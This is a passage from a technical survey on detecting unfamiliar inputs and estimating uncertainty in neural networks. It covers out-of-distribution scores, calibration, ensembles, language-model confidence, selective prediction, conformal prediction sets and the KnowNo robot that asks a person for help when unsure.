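No score performs best in every test. Nearest neighbours is the best of the five on near images for CIFAR-10 but ranks below MSP on near images for ImageNet. Energy improves on MSP by four points on far ImageNet images, but not on near ones. ASH, a method that prunes the network's activations before scoring, reached 95.7% on far ImageNet images but only 78.5% on far CIFAR-10 images. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a published ranking will hold on another task.

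On ImageNet, near images are harder to detect than far ones partly by definition. Because ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not easily decide by meaning which foreign images were near, so they grouped the datasets by how hard they were to detect.

The low results for Mahalanobis distance contrast with those in the original report. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The plain score caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Adjusting each input slightly and combining scores from several layers raised this to 96.4%. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work, including this study, for using the test images to choose such settings. Their benchmark uses separate foreign images for tuning. The networks and datasets also differ, so tuning is probably only part of the explanation.

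Newer and larger networks detect foreign images better but still miss many. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet against three foreign datasets, and the average FPR95 of MSP was 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was 77.4% for ResNet-50, an older standard network. It fell to 68.6% for a large version of CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions, and to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from pictures without labels. Using the largest logit as the score instead reduced the DINOv2 figure to 44.8%, which means the monitor would still miss almost half of the foreign images.

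The 2023 benchmark had already included CLIP, used as a classifier that compares a picture with written class names. CLIP was much better than a conventional classifier at detecting far images, but the results on near images were inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that most scores did not work when CLIP was used this way.

Object detection has received far less attention. In 2026, Dario and colleagues still found very few scores designed for it. The task is harder to score because a detector returns a separate answer for each box, and when it misses an object, there is no box for that object whose features or confidence a monitor could examine.

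### Why a likely image can still be foreign

A seemingly more direct method uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and estimates the density p(x), roughly how common an input like x is. A monitor could reject inputs with low density, but it could miss some unfamiliar ones. Several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that such models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

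Li and colleagues explain part of this with Bayes' rule. The probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio. Their example is a collection of pets with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed would typically make any one dog look 100 times more foreign than any one cat, which does not help detect a car. The monitor would need a coarser description, such as dog, cat or neither, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

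A density model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian clusters to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one. At each step, the model fitted familiar data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

One reply is to test whether an input is typical rather than how dense its location is. In a bell curve with d dimensions, the densest point is the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it, so a sample at the exact centre would be suspicious despite its high density. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this kind. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property someone chooses to check. For example, the centre looks normal if the property is the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for ordinary samples.

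### What familiar data cannot teach

Every score so far has to work without knowing what the foreign inputs will be, which can make it less accurate than a score built for those inputs. For example, suppose familiar inputs x follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If engineers knew this, they would use x itself as the score, with an AUROC of 0.92. Otherwise, they might use the distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.86. The distance score is safer, because if the foreign inputs were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would stay at 0.86 while that of x would drop to 0.08. No score can separate the familiar and foreign inputs perfectly, because their distributions overlap.

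In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can, with enough examples, come as close as desired to the best possible detector. They proved this impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and foreign data overlap, and found conditions under which it is possible. The theorems rule out a guarantee against every kind of foreign input, but they do not rule out a detector for a restricted set of changes, such as those that a fixed camera above one landing site might record.

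Li and colleagues add the objection that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, which may not be enough to distinguish an unfamiliar class. They trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Output scores can fail in the same way. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

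To measure how much a classifier's features leave out, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign inputs, which no real monitor could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD fell more than 5% short of perfect. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. The best score available to a real monitor did considerably worse than the linear classifier, and much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the foreign dataset. Choosing the right features for one dataset made detection of other datasets worse.

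One remedy, called outlier exposure, is to include foreign images in training and teach the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives one. On near images for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.8% with this method and 88.0% with ordinary training and MSP. They found that it helps mainly when the foreign test images resemble those used in training. It can also reduce the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance has changed, by more than 10% in experiments by Li and colleagues.

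Engineers can instead add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Combining feature scores with output scores also gave uneven gains, because both scores rely on the same features and can fail together.

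The remaining option is to use networks trained on much broader data. This helps to some extent, as the DINOv2 results show, but benchmarks can overstate the benefit. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some networks, so they are not very far from those networks' training data. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for such networks, while accuracy on familiar classes barely changed. Broad training is still worthwhile for a deployed system, but its monitor should be tested on images that were not used at any stage of the network's training.

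Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers in this way is "fundamentally flawed". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that these scores detect many foreign inputs, especially those far from the training data, but that nobody can tell from familiar data alone which foreign inputs the scores will miss.

### Unfamiliar but correct, familiar but wrong

Guérin and colleagues argued that even a perfect OOD detector would be an imperfect safety monitor, because resemblance to training data is a rough proxy for error. Dario and colleagues showed how rough it can be in their runway experiments. They corrupted test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness, and applied the check on four image properties. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, drew a false box, or placed a box that did not closely match the real runway.

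Although the heaviest fog was plainly unfamiliar, the network was still right on 71% of the images. The monitor rejected 95% of all images, including nearly all of those the network got right. Its availability cost, the share of all images it rejected although the network's answer was correct, was 67%.

Medium-strength frosted blur, by contrast, raised the network's error rate from 20% on the clean test images to 39%. The monitor rejected 19% of images in both cases, so its alarm rate did not reflect the increase in errors. The network had got most of the rejected images right. The blur evidently changed something that affected the network's accuracy without moving brightness, saturation, entropy or edges far outside their usual range.

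Language models can show a similar mismatch. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The foreign sentences came from a dataset of image captions that uses the same three labels. Output scores detected them no better than guessing, with an FPR95 of about 95%. But accepting an input was the right decision wherever BART answered correctly.

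The choice of goal also changes how to interpret a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests after adding blurred, redrawn and newly collected pictures of familiar classes to the familiar images. The AUROC of MSP on near images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because the monitor tended to flag the added pictures as foreign. They count this as a fault because the pictures still show familiar classes. But the classifier's accuracy on the expanded set of familiar images had also dropped, from 76% to 54%, so many of those alarms may have been justified because the classifier had mislabeled the pictures.

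Ambiguous pictures raise the same issue even when the data hasn't changed. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that networks are less certain about these than about other familiar pictures. They treat this as a defect of confidence-based scores, because the scores can't reliably separate ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones. But someone who needs to know whether the answer is right may want the monitor to detect that low confidence.

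Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Guérin and colleagues would not find this sufficient, because they judge monitors by the errors they catch. The better target depends on how the alarm will be used. A team collecting new training data needs to find unfamiliar inputs, including those the network handles well. A pilot on final approach needs to know when the network's answer is wrong, even if the input is familiar.

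Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD monitoring for checks on the input, because an unusual feature vector or low confidence may result from either the input itself or the network's failure to process it correctly. By their definition, MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM monitor the model scope, and engineers should grade them on how well they detect the network's errors. They would run the input checks first, even if this means rejecting harmless images, because they assume that severe corruptions are rare. That assumption needs evidence from the place where the system will operate, since fog may be much more common at some airports than at others.

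## Estimating the model's own uncertainty

When a network reports a runway with 90% confidence, that number is a calibrated probability if nine in ten such reports are right. A monitor can use a calibrated probability as a score without comparing the image with any training data. Engineers therefore need to know how often the network's confidence is calibrated, and whether it stays calibrated in unfamiliar conditions.

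### Making confidence match accuracy

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort test answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a network gives 100 answers. It gives 60 at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, so *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also reports the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the true labels.

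A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good monitor. A network that is right on 70% of images and reports 70% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are right. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers can compute AUROC on those two groups instead of on familiar and foreign images.

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recommended it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after finding that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. It divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax step. Engineers choose the T that makes the true labels of held-out examples most probable. For the logits (10, 7), the top probability is 0.953 with T = 1 and 0.818 with T = 2. Scaling never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also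 preserves the ranking of images by confidence, so it can lower the ECE without changing the AUROC.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, such as a frame so blurred that nobody could tell a pedestrian from a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. The paper illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from little data.

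A single softmax output mixes the model's own uncertainty with the uncertainty in the data. A deep ensemble is meant to separate them. It consists of several networks trained on the same data, each from a different random start. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It runs the network several times on the same input and switches off a different random selection of units each time.

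Both methods produce N probability vectors p_1, …, p_N with an average q. The entropy H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c measures how spread out a vector is over the classes c. The usual decomposition is:

- total uncertainty = H(q)
- data uncertainty = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i)
- model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Suppose two ensembles both give an average probability of 0.5 for a pedestrian. In the first, every member gives 0.5. In the second, half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Total uncertainty is 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) in both. Subtracting the members' average entropy from this total gives the uncertainty due to disagreement. Each member of the first ensemble has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the result is zero. Each member of the second has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the result is 0.637 nats. A better camera or a closer look may help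 in the first case, and more training data may help in the second. The distinction may not matter for a system that only decides whether to brake.

### Criticism of the decomposition

The disagreement term is zero whenever the members agree, even if they agree because they all lack the same information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer et al., 2022) therefore calls it a measure of divergence rather than of ignorance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found that none gave separate estimates of the two uncertainties in practice.

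Part of the problem comes from the arithmetic of the formula. Suppose one of two ensemble members gives a class 100% and the other gives it 90%. The formula attributes 0.163 nats to ambiguity in the data and only 0.036 to disagreement between the members, even though one member's prediction has no uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of the two terms, and that in very confident predictions the data term must exceed the disagreement term. Adding members reduces the range of impossible combinations.

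Larger networks are more confident, so they reach the limit more often. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues trained ensembles of networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. Disagreement's share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and the data uncertainty term often detected unfamiliar images better than the disagreement term did.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages over many smaller networks inside it, which would make any two wide networks alike. He found that as networks trained on handwritten digits grew wider, they disagreed less with each other but became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Disagreement values can therefore become much smaller while still ranking inputs in a useful order, so a monitor that applies a small model's alarm threshold to a large model could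 fail to raise an alarm.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2024 critique of the distinction between the two, treats disagreement as an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and shows that this estimate can be very inaccurate. It also reports experiments in which disagreement was better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. That is a good reason to keep computing disagreement, but errors matter less when choosing training data than when deciding whether to trust a landing system.

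### Calibration after a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They found that calibration got worse as the shift grew and that deep ensembles generally performed better under shift than more complicated methods, and both findings became standard advice.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer vision models with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer models were underconfident, meaning their answers were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

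The researchers then corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in every model. The older models, already overconfident, became more so, while the newer ones became less underconfident and their ECE fell. Temperature scaling could remove that initial underconfidence. In EVA, another of the newer models, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. A temperature fitted only to clean images can therefore make confidence less reliable in the conditions a monitor is meant to detect.

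Artificial damage to images may not resemble the changes that occur in hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or tissue stain. Ensembles of three were better calibrated under shift than single models, regardless of the recalibration method. Scaling each member before averaging worked better than scaling the average on shifted images, but worse on familiar ones. For single models, including a few unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature also improved calibration under shift, though it sometimes harmed calibration on familiar images. For ensembles, it often harmed calibration under shift too.

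### Scoring a language model's answer

A language model generates its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. A simple confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which does not penalise long answers. Alternatively, a monitor can prompt the model with the same question several times and count how many answers match the most common one, or prompt the model to output its confidence in words or numbers.

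The token score depends heavily on how engineers measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four question sets, then changed only the text placed before each answer when computing its probability. After the bare question, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, little better than guessing. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it reached 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, so either method can look better depending on the text used to compute the token score. Even with the original prompt, the token score was overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

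Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement in three open models that write out long chains of reasoning. The table gives AUROC in percent. The combined score is the unweighted average of stated confidence and agreement.

| Score | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
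|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined, 2 answers | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Combined, 8 answers | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Combining the two scores over two answers worked better than using either score alone over eight. This considerably reduces computation, since each extra answer requires another long chain of reasoning. Performance also depends on the subject, and a single stated confidence reached only 57.4% on law questions.

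For short factual questions, one answer may be enough to estimate uncertainty. *The First Token Knows* (2026) describes a score based on the answer's first token and tests it on three models with two question sets. The score was the best method in five of the six pairings of model and question set, ahead of agreement among ten sampled answers, and nearly tied for best in the sixth. Stated confidence averaged 0.700.

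Stated confidence is also coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that, in an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the five most common numbers made up 92% of all stated values. Moving an alarm threshold within the gap between two of those numbers would barely change which cases trigger the alarm. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model could have written gave a finer score and raised AUROC by 0.9 percentage points.

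All these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty scores that work well on unambiguous questions perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) offers a reason. When a question has two readings, a model may settle on one and answer consistently, which makes its uncertainty look low. When a question has several correct answers, the sampled answers vary even though each is right. A monitor based on agreement would therefore miss some errors when the model settles on one reading, and raise false alarms when several answers are correct.

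Training a model to state better confidence helps, but unevenly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training, using confidence averaged over the answers that agreed, reduced ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on in-distribution questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on OOD ones. The gap existed before the training, so the OOD questions may be harder to judge. An engineer who measured only the in-distribution error would still underestimate the OOD error by about half.

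### Declining the least certain cases

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the case to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the system's performance with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Coverage has a different meaning for prediction sets, where it is how often a list of possible answers contains the true one.

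A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold moves. Suppose a classifier labels ten scans, ranked from the one it is most confident about to the one it is least confident about, and gets the fifth, ninth and tenth wrong.

| Scans answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 3 |
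| 4 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, is the classifier's ordinary error rate. A useful score makes the curve drop steeply as coverage decreases, while a random score leaves it roughly flat. The rise at 50% comes from the confident mistake on the fifth scan. Avoiding that mistake means withholding three correct answers, a 30% loss of availability. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. For Kim and Kang's token scores, the area was 0.496 after the bare question and 0.392 after the original prompt.

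More elaborate uncertainty estimates do not always improve the curve. In the image experiments in *SelectiveNet* (2019), Monte Carlo dropout and plain softmax confidence performed about equally well. A network trained from the start with an option to decline to predict did better than either in most tests.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also aim to choose the threshold so that selective risk stays below a target with high probability. Their method assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the old curve no longer shows what error rate to expect at a given threshold.

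### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose engineers train five copies of Li and colleagues' car-and-truck network on the same pictures from different random starts, and all five give a picture of a dog a 99% probability of being a truck. The total uncertainty is 0.056 nats, and the disagreement among the copies is zero. An easy picture of a truck could produce the same numbers, so no threshold on either would reject the dog without also rejecting the truck.

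Networks trained from different starting weights can still behave alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected road sensors. Each ensemble's members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Under covariate shift their errors grew, yet they still agreed, and ensembling improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%.

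*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, explains that neither an ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout compares an input with the training data. Both methods flag an unfamiliar input only if their networks happen to disagree about it. Repeated answers from one language model have even more in common, since they come from the same weights. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most uncertainty methods for language models measure consistency, so they miss errors the model repeats every time.

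The calibration gains that Roschewitz and colleagues measured don't rule out this failure, because they are averages over many images, and an ensemble can improve the average while its members still share some confident mistakes. Engineers can look for those mistakes by running the ensemble on labelled examples from unfamiliar conditions and counting the errors on which every member agrees. Adding members trained on the same data may not reduce that count much. Members trained on different data are more likely to help, as is a separate check on the input if it uses features the ensemble lacks.

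## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. The coverage guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that it is most useful when engineers already have a model that works well, because it measures the uncertainty of the model's answers but does not improve them.

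The original version of conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large network. Split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002, trains the model once and uses separate examples for calibration.

### From scores to a set

Engineers start with a trained model, a calibration set of n labelled examples that the model never trained on, and an error level α, such as 10%. The procedure, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) present it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, has four steps:

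1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse label y fits input x. For a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the probability the model gives to y.
2. Compute this score for every calibration example, using its true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q̂, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q̂.

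With 99 calibration examples and an error level of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

| New input | Model's probabilities | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 1 |
| Ambiguous picture | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 3 |
| Strange picture, confidently misread | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 |

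A very small calibration set makes the procedure useless. At an error level of 10%, eight examples give k = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the cut-off is infinite and every prediction set contains every label. That error level needs at least nine examples, and an error level of 1% needs at least 99.

### Why the rank of a score is enough

The guarantee is

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X_new) is the prediction set for the new input and Y_new is its true label. It holds for any model and any size of calibration set, provided that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes what is left. Ninety-nine frames from one landing followed by a frame from another airport are not, because the last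 frame is recognisably different. Such changes can cost the method its guarantee.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. In the example, the new case, scored with its true label, joins the 99 calibration examples to give 100 scores. The model was fixed beforehand, so these scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

If the true label's score has rank 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest of them and the label is included in the set. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the label is excluded. The chance that the set includes the true label is 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it.

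The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that guesses at random gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are much larger.

Conformal prediction is also a form of hypothesis testing. Each candidate label gets a p-value, (1 + m)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and m is the number of those at least as high as the label's score. The prediction set contains the labels whose p-value exceeds α. If five of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as a label's score, its p-value is 0.06, so a set built for a 10% error level (α = 0.10) excludes it.

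### What the size of a set reveals

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a set had more than one label would catch the ambiguous picture in the table but miss the strange one, because the score depends entirely on the model's confidence. Li and colleagues' car-and-truck network would probably return only one label for a picture of a dog, so a single label doesn't show that an input is familiar.

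Sets can also be empty. This cannot happen in the example, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least one third. But a better model produces a lower cut-off. If q̂ were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60, and the ambiguous picture would get an empty set.

Empty sets are common when the model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. Suppose a model's top label is right in 97% of cases and its sets contain the true label in exactly 90%. Then in at least 7% of cases, the top label is right but missing from the set. With this score, every non-empty set includes the top label, so these sets must be empty. An empty set here means low confidence and doesn't show that the input belongs to an unknown class. Engineers can treat an empty set as an alarm or add the top label to it, which cannot reduce coverage.

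*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another score, meant to make set size follow the difficulty of the case more closely. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. For the ambiguous picture, the three labels score 0.45, 0.80 and 1.00, so a cut-off of 0.95 would admit the first two. The strange picture's top label scores 0.97, above the cut-off, so the set is empty because the model was too confident. Anyone who uses empty sets as a signal therefore needs to know which score produced them.

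When the answer is a number, such as the distance to a runway, the set is an interval. If the score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, every interval is f(x) ± q̂, so the width is the same for clear and foggy pictures and does not show which are harder. Engineers can instead divide the error by σ̂(x), the model's estimate of its typical error on that input, which gives f(x) ± q̂σ̂(x). With q̂ = 2, the interval extends 20 metres either side where σ̂ is 10 metres, and 100 metres where it is 50. Average coverage holds even if σ̂ is inaccurate, but the width is then a poor guide to difficulty.

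### An average over cases

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new cases, but a team normally draws only one calibration set and keeps the resulting cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent examples whose scores have no ties, the coverage of future cases with that cut-off follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples and a 10% error level, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. One team's cut-off might cover 87% of future cases and another's 93%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to just under one point. A team that wants to be nearly sure of at least 90% coverage from its own calibration set can set a slightly lower error level.

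A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her intervals could contain the true result for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. This could happen if 4% of her patients are under 25 and the intervals are correct for 99% of the others. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

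What a patient would want is conditional coverage:

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new) | X_new = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population when x varies continuously. Any method that does must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every such x, because a calibration set almost never contains another patient with exactly the same x. Without further assumptions, outcomes at that x could be quite different from those nearby, so the interval has to allow for every possibility.

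Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in *every* subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within one subgroup containing 10% of patients, its error rate would be 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. They proved that no method can give essentially shorter intervals on average than this kind of solution.

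These theorems apply to guarantees that assume nothing about the population. If outcomes change smoothly with x, coverage can approach the conditional target as data accumulate. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) is one of many later attempts to improve on a guarantee of average coverage. A simpler option is to choose a few groups in advance and calculate a separate cut-off for each. A landing system might have one for noon and another for late afternoon. This works for groups with enough calibration examples, but engineers usually have few or no examples of an unfamiliar condition.

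### Rare classes

Engineers can also set a separate cut-off for each class, using only that class's calibration examples. This guarantees the chosen coverage within every class, but it requires enough calibration examples of each, which is difficult for rare classes. At a 10% error level, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite cut-off, so its label is included in every prediction set.

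*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) measured this drawback on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. All the methods in the table had a target of 90% overall coverage.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
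| One cut-off, score adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |

With a single cut-off, the sets look excellent on average but fail at least half the time for well over a third of the species. The counts are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images, though Ding and colleagues obtained similar overall results on a reduced dataset with 100 test images per species.

The adjusted score divides the model's probability for a species by that species' share of the training data. A common species with a probability of 0.60 and a 2% share scores 30. A rare species with a probability of 0.05 and a 0.01% share scores 500, so it enters the set first. This score kept the overall guarantee and more than halved the number of badly covered species, but it added an average of one name to each set.

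Ding and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the two kinds of cut-off. With 99% of the weight on the species' own cut-off, the sets shrank from an average of 780 names to 7.6. The reduction is so large because the model gives most rare species a probability close to zero. If the common cut-off is 0.80 and a rare species' own cut-off is 1, the highest possible score, the weighted average is 0.998. The set then includes that species only if its probability is at least 0.002, which excludes most rare species. The proven overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

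A driving network has the same problem with wheelchair users or overturned trucks. Its sets could reach 90% coverage overall while usually omitting the correct label in these cases, so engineers should check coverage for each dangerous class separately.

### Robots that ask for help

A prediction set can trigger a question as well as an alarm. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. One of its examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter.

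The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns a probability to each option, and those that pass a conformal cut-off form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the correct option or stops the robot if none is correct. If the person answers correctly, a plan can fail only when the set omits the correct step, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the rate of correct plans.

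The researchers used 400 calibration scenarios. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. They made the cut-off slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% probability.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot encounters next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, and define the confidence for a task as the lowest probability the model gives to any of its correct steps. If that probability passes the cut-off, every correct step passes too, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing what comes later.

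KnowNo was compared on real robots with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a fixed level. That level was tuned in simulation to give the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
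| Sorting toy food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | – | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | 51% | – | Never |

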